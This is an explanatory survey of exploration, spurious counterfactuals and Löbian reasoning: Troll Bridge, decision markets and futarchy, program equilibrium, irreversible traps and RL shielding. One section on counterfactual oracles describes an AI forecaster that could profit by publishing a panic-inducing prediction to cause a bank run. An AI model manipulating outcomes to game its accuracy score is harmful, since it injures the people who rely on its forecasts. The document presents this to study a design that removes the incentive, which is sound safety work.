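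Stuart Armstrong objected that the argument seems to depend on details of the agent's program, such as what it does when no other clause applies. If the agent crosses by default, the proof fails. Demski replied that one can change the troll to also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default or because of a tie. The agent then no longer reasons as if it controlled the consistency of arithmetic, but it still refuses to cross because crossing would show that something had gone wrong with it.

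Another reader questioned whether the argument applies to an agent that has not yet found all the relevant proofs. Such an agent might cross because it hasn't seen the proof of X. If □X is redefined to mean "the agent finds a proof of X", the usual form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski pointed to Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for limited proof searches, which needs extra assumptions. The agent has to find this proof eventually and trust it, but it doesn't have to know every logical truth.

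### Crossing safely for years, then stopping

Demski's third agent faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random to find out whether the bridge is safe. Randomness also counts as a dumb reason to cross, so the troll now blows up the bridge on those rounds too.

The Löbian argument barely changes. Suppose there is a proof that crossing brings −10 on a given round, and the agent crosses on that round. Given the proof, the agent would not have chosen crossing for its payoff, so either it was exploring or the chicken clause fired. The bridge explodes in both cases, so a proof that crossing brings −10 implies that it does. The agent can prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves that crossing brings −10.

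Demski claims that an agent using a logical inductor may keep crossing for a long time, reliably getting 10 whenever it crosses on purpose, and then stop when it finds the Löbian proof. It would stop because of the proof, even though none of its deliberate crossings had gone wrong.

*Troll Bridge* leaves out the proof of this claim, but Demski had sketched one in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), though he warned that he had not checked it in detail. The sketch covers the two-stage agent from the previous section, which uses an early market to choose its policy. Giving that market less time only delays the result, because the market eventually finds the proof as long as its computing time keeps growing.

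Paul Christiano doubted the sketch and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the initial wealth were determined to cross. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) finds that the answer depends on how the market treats proofs. If a statement's price jumps to 1 as soon as the prover lists it, the agent probably stops crossing. The standard logical inductor also seems vulnerable. Its algorithm scales down any trade that could lose more than the trader's budget, but shares in a proved statement can't lose money, so a trader may buy any number of them. If a proof appeared that crossing was bad, even a poor trader could place an order as large as the biggest number it could name and outweigh the rich one. A proof of X would then make the agent act on X, which is the link Löb's theorem needs.

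The post breaks the link by capping the size of each trade according to the trader's remaining wealth. In its version, crossing safely is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. A rich "enforcer" buys contracts on a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. This keeps the expected value of crossing just above that of staying, so the agent crosses. Deliberate crossings succeed, so the enforcer usually wins its bets and stays rich. Other traders could not outbid the enforcer even if a proof of disaster appeared. The Löbian argument therefore fails, and there is no reason to expect such a proof.

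The enforcer resembles the rich trader that kept the 10 looking worthless, but its bets are true and get settled. The post calls this construction "horribly hacky", and it is not a full solution. It assumes that news of explosions doesn't arrive systematically earlier than news of safe crossings, and it relies on an unproved claim that a gambler with bad odds almost never overtakes a much richer opponent. A trader whose bets grow fast enough can also exploit the capped market, so the market is not strictly a logical inductor, although the post argues that all the theorems in the original paper still hold.

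Demski later objected that the theory of belief gives no reason to prefer such loose markets. A market that responds faster to proofs is better by ordinary standards, because it leaves less free money for traders, but in this case it leads to the worse decision.

### A learner that doesn't reason about itself

An ordinary reinforcement learner does not use proofs, but a troll that punishes exploration can still mislead it. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 crosses at random on 5 per cent of rounds and correctly values staying at 0. If its starting estimate for crossing is −1, it crosses only at random, gets −10 every time, and never learns that a deliberate crossing is safe.

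If its starting estimate is +1, it crosses on purpose and gets 10. Its average for crossing, including the explosions, settles at about 8.9, and it keeps crossing. (It could be unlucky. Under the averaging rule used for the bandits, the first result replaces the starting estimate, so a learner whose first crossing is random drops to −10 and never crosses on purpose again. The chance of this is about 5 per cent.)

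In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski gives two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could cross safely if it chose to. The epsilon-greedy learner fails the first test, because whether it crosses depends on its starting estimate and its luck.

A stricter troll could make every learner fail by also blowing up the bridge when the agent has no record of successful crossings, because no learner could then build up such a record. But this problem fails the second test, since the agent has no way across and makes no mistake by staying.

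### Is the problem unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* calls Troll Bridge a bad argument against exploration steps because one can design a similar troll for almost any learning method. If a learner gives untried actions a bonus for the information they would bring, the troll can blow up the bridge when that bonus is large. A troll could even defeat people by watching for the thought "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens". The post argues that learners find out what causes what by experimenting, so one shouldn't expect them to perform well in an environment that punishes experimenting itself.

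The post suggested that Thompson sampling might be an exception, because it has no separate exploration step. A commenter pointed out that it still randomises its beliefs. The author agreed that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the action the learner ranked highest.

The charge of unfairness is convincing for the epsilon-greedy learner, which can learn only from its own trials, but much less so for an agent that reasons about itself. An exploring logical inductor may already have a long record of safe deliberate crossings, so the troll hasn't deprived it of the evidence it needs. It stops crossing because of a proof about its own program, and the probabilistic agent makes the same mistake without running any experiments.

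### Is the agent right to refuse?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was reasoning sensibly. One restated the first version this way: If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up, and I should not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she decides against it. She treats the move as evidence about her skill before working out whether the move is good.

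The reader replied that such evidence can be worth heeding. Someone whose skill varies from day to day, and who notices herself drawn to a foolish-looking move, has reason to expect more mistakes. Demski conceded this, but maintained that the inference is circular if the only reason for thinking a move foolish is that one expects to play badly after it. He was willing to accept that the proof-based agent's inference might not be circular, because that agent never takes risks and so would cross only if something had gone wrong. The probabilistic agent, however, could cross as a calculated risk, and its only reason to think crossing foolish is the Löbian proof.

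Another commenter thought the agent was reasoning as an outside observer should. An observer who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is broken and expect an explosion. But the agent, while deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. This fits Eisenstat's diagnosis, and the two sentences about Oswald in the first section differ in the same way. "If the agent crosses, the bridge explodes" is true of this agent only because it never crosses, so it doesn't follow that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed.

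Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that follows the theory may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Similarly, the agent at the bridge treats crossing as a sign of broken logic. In both cases the agent treats its own action as an observation and infers other facts from it.

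### Keeping the rule or dropping it

Demski calls the problem a "catch-22" for designers. An agent without a chicken rule can prove that the 10 is worthless and so leave it, while an agent with the rule can prove that the bridge will explode and so stay off it. Dropping the rule would be the worse choice, because ordinary spurious proofs arise far more easily than trolls. Demski doesn't expect many AI systems to meet anything like the troll, and uses the case to test theories of counterfactuals.

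A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* hoped for a compromise in which an agent relies on the chicken rule to reason about its options but can decide not to use it in cases like Troll Bridge. The agent would then have to judge where the rule is useful, using beliefs that depend on the rule.

Another suggestion was for the agent to stop thinking before it finds the proof. A sensible person would think "I'm usually fairly reasonable, so I'll be fine" and walk across. Demski objects that the Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when a logical inductor's prices may still be nonsense. The agent would also have no way to correct itself if it wrongly decided that some line of thought was harmful. A variant in which the agent returns to an earlier state of belief after finding a bad proof has a similar weakness, because the agent must somehow avoid finding the proof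 again, and whatever steers it away carries information about what it found.

### Letting the counterfactual ignore the proof

Demski's 2021 proposal starts from two claims that seem to conflict. The first is that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional expectations, because otherwise someone can sell it a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The second is that an agent fails at Troll Bridge if it computes its counterfactuals from its conditional expectations.

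His solution is to store them as separate quantities, which agree in every situation that arises but may differ in situations the agent only considers. The agent treats C(B given A), meaning "B would happen if I did A", as basic rather than calculating it from other probabilities. C must at least satisfy the rule that if C(B given A) holds and the agent does A, then B happens. Experience can therefore refute a counterfactual about an action the agent takes.

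Suppose the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If we assume, as in the Löbian argument, that X has a proof, the conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent acts on the counterfactual expectation, so it crosses. Expecting a good outcome is not a dumb reason to cross, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10. The step from □X to X therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can't supply a proof of X. Without that proof, the conditional expectation also stays at 10, so the two expectations disagree only in the imagined case.

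Demski argues that if the troll blew up the bridge whenever the two would disagree, it would punish everyone who doesn't decide by conditional expectation. Those who do decide that way refuse to cross anyway, so nobody could get across and the problem would fail his second test.

One reader worried that the agent would keep believing the crossing was safe even after proving it wasn't. Demski accepts this, because any agent whose expectations follow everything it can prove will fall for the troll. He would base the counterfactual on experience, such as a long record of safe crossings. Under his proposal, the agent also wouldn't have to ignore a real proof, because the proof wouldn't exist.

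Making the two quantities agree without defining one by the other is harder, and Demski says in the post that he has not constructed a way to do it. With only the rule above, an agent can cross the bridge but may never learn from Newcomb's problem. Suppose the transparent box holds 1 dollar and the opaque one holds 10 dollars or nothing, and the agent takes only the opaque box and gets 10 dollars. A trader who thinks the contents were already fixed predicts that taking both would have brought 11 dollars, while a trader who trusts the predictor predicts 1 dollar. The market must also price this counterfactual, but no outcome ever settles it. If the first trader dominates the market, the price moves to 11 and the second trader loses money despite being right.

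An ordinary conditional bet would be void here, which avoids the loss, but such bets respond to proofs, so the Troll Bridge problem returns. Demski would like a bet that is also void here but doesn't automatically respond to a proof that the action leads to some outcome. This means giving up the ratio formula even where the probabilities are positive, which is more radical than what Hájek recommends. An agent that used Demski's kind of bet would probably still need a chicken rule, but it could also cross because the bets favoured crossing, and that possibility would be enough to block the Löbian argument.

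Even then, the wrong initial distribution of wealth among the traders could again make the agent refuse to cross, as Demski conceded in the discussion of the proposal. The proposal permits a rational agent to cross but doesn't guarantee that it will, so it falls short of a solution. It does remove what made the original problem so strange, which was that no starting beliefs could help.

Demski has since worked on the related question of when an agent that could change itself or build a successor would keep its way of deciding. Researchers say that a design "tiles" if the agent would keep it in this way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. Löb's theorem had blocked earlier attempts with agents that needed proofs, and the paper builds on Stuart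 Armstrong's observation that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Tiling could also help researchers choose between kinds of counterfactual. Demski suspected in 2021 that an agent with nearly unrestricted counterfactuals would want to replace itself once it expected Newcomblike problems, but that an agent whose counterfactuals match its conditional expectations would not.

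## Where does a small random chance do what its designers want?

Trolls and predictors spoil exploration because they respond to it. Designers of an institution or program can often prevent such responses, since they decide when to randomise, who finds out and which results count. In some of these designs, a small random chance provably helps.

### Paying for forecasts about rejected options

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which forecasters predict the result of each option, in a separate market, before someone chooses one. The decision-maker takes the option with the best forecast, pays the forecasters in that market according to what happens, and cancels all bets on the other options. Nobody sees what would have happened under those options, so forecasts about them are never scored.

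Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how a forecaster can profit from this. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays her for how much she improves on the previous forecast, using the quadratic scoring rule. A forecast that gives probability p to what actually happens scores

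2p − p² − (1 − p)².

In a single market, this rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who replaces a wrong probability with her own belief expects to gain twice the square of the difference between the two.

If she reports honestly here, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change the forecast for wind. But if she also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse option, and she expects to earn 2 × (1/3)², or about 0.22. Nobody tests her claim about wind, so she expects to profit from creating a spurious counterfactual.

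Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule can always make honesty the single best report in such a market unless the decision-maker gives every option a positive probability. Suppose wind has no chance of being chosen, and two forecasters disagree only about wind. Any report then earns both the same expected payment, so the same report is best for both, even though honesty would require them to report differently.

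Giving every option a positive probability is also enough to keep forecasters from gaining by influencing the company's choice, if the company divides each forecaster's score by the probability of the option it took. The probability then cancels on average, as in importance weighting, so forecasters expect the same payment as if the company tried every option.

Suppose the company takes the better-looking option 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the company has a 1 per cent chance of choosing solar, and her correction earns 0.01 × (0.22 / 0.01) = 0.22 on average. If she lies about wind, the chance of solar rises to 99 per cent, but her correction still earns 0.22 on average. Her false forecast for wind now loses her 0.01 × (0.32 / 0.01) = 0.32 on average, so she has an overall expected loss of about 0.10.

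The payments become rare and large. An honest forecaster gets nothing in the 99 per cent of cases where the company chooses wind. When it chooses solar, she receives about 67 if solar makes a loss and owes about 67 if solar makes a profit. If solar's chance were 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, these amounts would be about 6,700. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the organiser's worst-case loss grows without limit as an option's probability approaches zero. The budget therefore sets a minimum probability. With 100 to spend, the company could not reduce solar's chance below about 0.67 per cent.

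The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment and consider only the payment for their current report. A forecaster who can report again later may gain by misleading the others first and correcting them afterwards. Forecasters must also believe that the company will take the worse-looking option when the draw requires it. Chen and colleagues doubt this, because a manager who has just learned which of two developers is faster won't want to hire the slower one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), which has forecasters trade securities, still requires every option to have a positive probability.

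The requirement applies to a market that needs honest forecasts for every option. Chen and colleagues also show that a company that only wants one expert to recommend the best option can reward honesty without randomising.

### Do decision markets show what a decision would cause?

Hanson also proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose the goals and decision markets choose the policies. In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this cannot work because the markets' prices are conditional expectations. If the chair of Tesla's board fired Elon Musk, for example, traders might infer that she hated him and would harm the company in other ways to hurt him. The expected share price given a firing could therefore be low even if firing him would raise the share price.

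Dynomight argued that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that this is heads. The organiser flips the coin whose contracts cost more, pays 1 dollar per contract if it lands heads, and cancels the bets on the other coin. A trader may pay more for B than for A, because others may find out which way B lands. If it always lands heads, they will bid up its price and her contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser will flip A, and she will get her money back.

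A user of the betting site Manifold set up this market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before it closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of B rose to about 90 per cent. The final prices were still a good guide because everyone knew about B by then. Dynomight therefore suggested a version in which, each day, an announcement about B and an immediate close are equally likely. Until the announcement, a contract on B is worth about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organiser flips B, although A is slightly more likely to land heads.

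Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both markets have biased prices. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, announcing when the decision will come, and making "wait" a separate option.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that a market can create the bias by itself. Suppose traders believe that a country would approve a giant bronze bull only in prosperous times. Approval then suggests a strong economy, so contracts that depend on approval rise in price, and the market may approve a statue that wastes money. The essay's evidence from real organisations is thin. Ford ran markets on whether customers would like certain car features, and traders overvalued the unpopular ones. The essay suggests that traders took Ford's decision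 to test a feature as a sign of its merit, but Ford may also have cancelled some of these markets, which would have made overpaying less costly for traders.

Both sides have considered making occasional decisions at random as a solution. According to the essay, if a coin toss settles 5 per cent of decisions, the link between approval and a good economy keeps 95 per cent of its strength. This is correct if every bet pays at the same rate, but it omits the scaling that Chen and colleagues require.

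The two coins show how much this matters. Suppose the organiser announces the truth about B, then flips the coin with the higher price with probability 99 per cent and the other with probability 1 per cent. A trader buys a contract on B for p dollars before the announcement. Without scaling, her expected profit is

0.59 × 0.99 × (1 − p) − 0.41 × 0.01 × p,

which is zero at a price of about 99 cents. If the organiser divides each profit or loss by the probability of the flip, the 0.99 and the 0.01 cancel. Her expected profit becomes 0.59(1 − p) − 0.41p, or 0.59 − p, and the fair price is 59 cents. The random flips barely affect the price until the payments take account of how rare they are.

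*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes another way to remove the bias. The organiser cancels all bets 99.9 per cent of the time and can then use the prices to decide. The other 0.1 per cent of the time, the organiser chooses an option at random and settles the bets on it. Because bets are settled only after a random choice, traders have no reason to consider what a deliberate choice would reveal. Dynomight had suggested a similar scheme with a 20-sided die in 2022, so the two sides agree about the remedy more than their titles suggest.

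The papers disagree more about the drawbacks of a small random chance. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* imagines a wealthy contractor, Pork, Inc., competing for a public contract with a better but poorer firm. Officials settle 1 per cent of cases at random. In the other 99 per cent, they choose the firm with the higher market price 80 per cent of the time. If Pork bets on itself to keep its price higher, it wins the contract through the officials' choice in 79.2 per cent of cases, but its bets come due in only 0.5 per cent. It could therefore risk losing about 158 times the contract's value on those bets and still break even.

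Defenders of the scheme reply that everyone else's stakes can grow by the same factor. A sponsor could offer a thousand times the usual subsidy and get it back whenever the bets are cancelled. It could also run a thousand markets, settle one at random, and let traders use the same money in all of them. Correcting a false price would then be as profitable on average as in an ordinary market. But a trader would usually earn nothing and occasionally win or lose a fortune, so traders must be able to tolerate the risk. The essay is wrong that no payment rule can both reveal causal effects and let people act on them, but right that a wealthy manipulator has an advantage when settlement is rare.

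Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* proposes a more limited version, in which the organiser rejects 5 per cent of accepted changes at random but never adopts a rejected one. This tests what happens without some of the accepted changes, but a false market forecast can still keep a good proposal from ever being tried.

All these schemes measure the effect of a random choice, which may differ from the effect of a non-random one. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* found that the two differ in Newcomb's problem.

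### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Suppose a bank asks an AI system what share of its deposits customers will withdraw next week, and publishes the answer. In a normal week the figure is 2 or 8 per cent, with equal probability. If the system loses points equal to the square of its error, its best ordinary forecast is 5 per cent, which loses it 9 points. But if it forecasts 100 per cent, customers panic and withdraw everything. Its error is then zero, so rewarding the system for accuracy gives it a reason to cause a bank run.

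Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes this reward. A random event, with a probability of say 1 per cent, hides the system's answer from everyone until the week is over. The bank then compares the hidden answer with what happened and scores it. In the other 99 per cent of cases people read the answer, and the system gets a fixed score of zero whatever it says. If f is its forecast in per cent, its expected score is

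−0.01 × [(f − 5)² + 9].

The expected score is highest at f = 5. A forecast of 100 per cent now has an expected score of about −90 instead of zero, because customers who never see it don't panic. Customers' reaction to a published forecast doesn't appear in the formula. The 1 per cent chance of hiding the answer multiplies the whole expression, so a smaller chance would leave the best forecast unchanged, although the system would have fewer scored answers to learn from.

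The design requires that the system cannot tell in advance whether people will read its answer. If it could, it would have no reason to be accurate when people use its answer. Hidden answers must also stay hidden, and the event that hides them must not affect customers in any other way.

The system must also care only about its score for the present question. If it values later scores too, it might publish an answer this week that makes deposits easier to predict in a later week when its answer is hidden. The random event removes only the reward for influencing the present result.

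Even an honest answer predicts what will happen in a week when nobody reads it. If publishing a forecast of 5 per cent withdrawals reassures customers and withdrawals fall to 3 per cent, the forecast is wrong, and the system has no incentive to allow for the effect of publication. That is acceptable when people want to know what will happen if they do nothing, such as how far a disease would spread without a warning, but it is not enough when they plan to act on the answer and want to know what will happen then.

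### Ending an endless simulation

Random chance is useful for a different reason in games between programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each player submits a program, which receives the other programs' code and chooses an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies will cooperate, but if someone else writes the same program slightly differently, the two versions defect against each other.

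A more flexible program would run its opponent and copy what it does. But if both players submit such a program, each simulation starts another and none finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with programs that search for proofs and cooperate through Löb's theorem. Such proofs may be impossible to find if the opponent is a large neural network.

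Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) keeps the simulation and adds a small random chance. The program cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and does what the simulated opponent does. If both players use this program, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the probability that the chain has exactly n runs is

(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ × ε.

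A chain has 1/ε runs on average. With ε = 0.01, that is 100 runs, and the chance of more than 500 is about 0.7 per cent. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating anyone. The program that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

With the payoffs from the first section, an opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. An opponent that cooperates gets 2, so cooperating is better whenever ε is below one half. The random action only has to end the chain here, not teach the program anything. The choice of that action determines the result, because if the program instead defected outright with probability ε, the same copying would make both players defect.

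The method relies on simulations that finish and behave like the real opponent. It also fails with more players. With three, each program stops at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other two, so each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. With ε = 0.01 that is 1.98, and the chance that the process ever stops is about 1 per cent.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, giving them the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start. Every simulated program therefore has a lower count than the program that runs it, so no chain of simulations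 can be longer than the original count.

These simulations resemble the rounds of a repeated game, and the programs can respond to everything that happened in earlier rounds. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can support any average payoffs the players could reach together, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit her to. For example, a program can punish a defector because it can identify who defected first. In Oesterheld's version, a program that picks one of two opponents at random to simulate may detect a defection without being able to determine whether it was a punishment for an earlier one.

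Without a shared random sequence, the programs can still achieve this if each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. In other games, Cooper and colleagues show that programs that work by simulation cannot reach some of Tennenholtz's equilibria. Nobody has yet determined exactly which equilibria they can reach.

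## What does forced exploration cost when some mistakes are irreversible?

In the markets and forecasting schemes above, a bad random choice loses one contract or one week's score, and the next round starts afresh. In other settings, an agent may face a trap, a state from which it can never regain lost value. *Musings on Exploration* lists actions that an agent should not try at random, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits.

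### The arithmetic of traps

Suppose an agent has ten actions, one of them fatal, and takes the fatal one only when exploring. On each step it explores with probability ε = 0.01, choosing uniformly among all ten actions, so it takes the fatal action with probability 0.001. Its chance of surviving n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. Cutting ε to 0.0001 only delays this, as the chance of survival still falls to 37 per cent after 100,000 steps.

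Running many copies of an agent makes a fatal action likely to happen sooner, because a thousand copies take as many risks in one step as a single agent takes in a thousand. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the fatal action at each step, and the action destroys only the copy that takes it, the designer loses about one copy per step. But if the action destroys something all the copies depend on, there is a 63 per cent chance of losing everything on the first step.

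A designer might let exploration fade instead. The table compares a constant rate with two that shrink, still spread evenly over the ten actions.

| Chance of exploring on step n | Survival after 1,000 steps | Survival after 1,000,000 steps | Survival for ever | Chance of ever exploring a given harmless action, if the agent survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | practically 0 | 0 | 100% |
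| 1/n | 47% | 24% | 0 | 100% |
| 1/2ⁿ | 90% | 90% | 90% | about 10% |

At a rate of 1/n, ruin is certain but very slow. The chance of survival halves each time the number of steps grows about a thousandfold, and it drops below 1 per cent only after about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps. (In the last column, the figures for the first two rates assume that the world turns out to have no fatal action, because otherwise the agent would eventually die.) At a rate of 1/2ⁿ, the agent explores so rarely that it will probably live, but it will also probably never explore any particular action. If its estimate of a good action is too low, it has about a 90 per cent chance of never finding out.

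When an agent explores an action independently at each step, with probabilities that add up to infinity, it is certain to take a harmless action infinitely often, as the learning guarantees require. But it is also certain to take a fatal action eventually, and taking it once is enough to ruin the agent. Density-zero schedules have the same problem, because their probabilities also add up to infinity.

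The theory of exploring logical inductors cannot represent irreversible mistakes. *Musings on Exploration* points out that the theory scores each day separately, so nothing the agent does today can make later days worse.

Whether a world contains a trap also depends on how one describes one's uncertainty. A commenter on the post imagines an action A that leads to heaven with probability 70 per cent and hell otherwise, and an action B that gives even odds of heaven or hell. If these are chances within a single world, A is the better choice. But one could instead describe several possible worlds, each with fixed results. A is then a trap in some of them, and no agent can be sure of avoiding every trap. An agent that wants the best expected result takes A under either description, and the problem comes from requiring it to do well in every possible world.

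### Why a curious agent is destroyed or incapacitated

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a similar result for agents that may explore in any way, random or not. The agent acts forever without resets and receives rewards between 0 and 1. It cannot rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a program could compute. The value of its policy is a weighted average of future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

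The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position, with probability 1. Even an agent that has fallen into a trap where no action brings any reward counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption that, in the true environment, the agent's value does not approach 1, so the agent cannot get near-maximal rewards for ever. Under these conditions, any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed course of action for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

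If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it ends up without any reliable way to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer harm itself. They compare such an agent to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen.

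The proof shows that the agent has to try everything:

1. Suppose that, in some recurring situation, the agent tries a course of action five times and then never again.
2. Imagine a world identical to the real one until the sixth attempt, which brings maximal rewards for ever.
3. Since the agent never makes the sixth attempt, it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way.
4. In the imagined world, it keeps passing up a value of 1 while its own value stays lower. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, although a program could compute that world.
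5. So an asymptotically optimal agent repeats every course of action without end. If one of them destroys it with probability at least δ, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − δ)ᵏ, which goes to zero.

A weaker optimality condition, which requires only that the average shortfall go to zero, leads to nearly the same conclusion. Either destruction happens, or there is no longer a steady share of steps on which it is accessible.

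In such general environments, epsilon-exploration risks ruin without guaranteeing even this kind of optimality. Cohen and colleagues note that if ε is 1/t at step t, the agent may never learn about features of the world that appear only at exponentially rarer moments. If ε shrinks more slowly, the agent still misses even rarer features.

An agent can avoid the theorem by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In a simplified example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the switch never happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If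 the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Testing again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent takes the safe action forever, even if the other would have started giving rewards at step 200.

Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable behaviour, given what the alternative leads to. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. (Their own proposal is to leave exploration to a mentor.)

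### Allowing for one's own random moves

An agent that has to explore can take its own randomness into account. In cliff walking, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one side. The usual rewards, given in *Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019), are −1 for each step and −100 for going over the cliff. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge.

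Q-learning values each move as if the agent will choose the best action from then on. SARSA, which Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced in 1994, replaces that best action with the action a′ that the agent really takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

If a′ is a random step over the cliff, the loss lowers the estimate for the move that led to the edge.

Suppose the agent moves at random with probability ε = 0.1, choosing among four possible moves, and the shortest route passes ten squares beside the cliff. On each of those squares it steps over the edge with probability 0.025, so it falls on about 22 per cent of crossings and loses about 22 points on average. A route one row further back takes only two more steps. If the agent returns to this route as soon as it strays, it falls only after two random moves towards the cliff in a row, which happens on about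 0.6 per cent of crossings.

SARSA learns a route away from the cliff edge, while Q-learning learns the route along the edge and keeps falling off during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that SARSA's estimates also converge to the optimal values if ε shrinks to zero slowly enough, as in the schedules of Singh and colleagues. The edge route is then safe because the agent no longer makes random moves.

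SARSA estimates the value of going to the edge if the agent keeps making random moves, while Q-learning estimates the value if the agent stops exploring once it gets there. Similarly, perfect equilibrium assumes that a player allows for her own future slips, and quasi-perfect equilibrium assumes that she ignores them. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) formalizes SARSA's approach by looking for the best policy for an agent that will always make a fixed share of its moves at random.

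Both learners discover where the cliff is by falling off it, and the exercise returns them to the start after each fall. Taking random moves into account makes later falls rarer but doesn't prevent the first one.

### Shields, constraints and shorter lists of actions

To prevent the first fall, someone has to tell the agent about the danger beforehand. The simplest way is to remove the dangerous actions from its options. In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026), a simulated aircraft's controller still explores with probability ε, but chooses only among actions that keep the aircraft within its limits on the next step and leave it in a state from which it can stay safe. In the ten-action example, removing the fatal action lets the agent explore the other nine forever without risk. This resolves the conflict,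 provided the designer knows which action is fatal.

A shield makes the same kind of decision while the agent is running. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. It may remove unsafe actions from the list of options or, if an action is a number such as a steering angle, change it to a safe value.

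When outcomes are partly random, the shield needs a threshold. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the shield calculates the best achievable chance of staying safe over the next 100 steps for each action, and allows the action if that chance is at least 95 per cent. If no action qualifies, it allows only those within one percentage point of the safest.

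This shield does not count risks the agent has already taken, so many acceptable risks can add up to a large one. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead give the agent a budget for the total chance of an accident over the whole run. An agent with a budget of 5 per cent might take a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with a budget of 10 per cent or zero. The average is still 5 per cent, so the overall chance of an accident stays within the limit.

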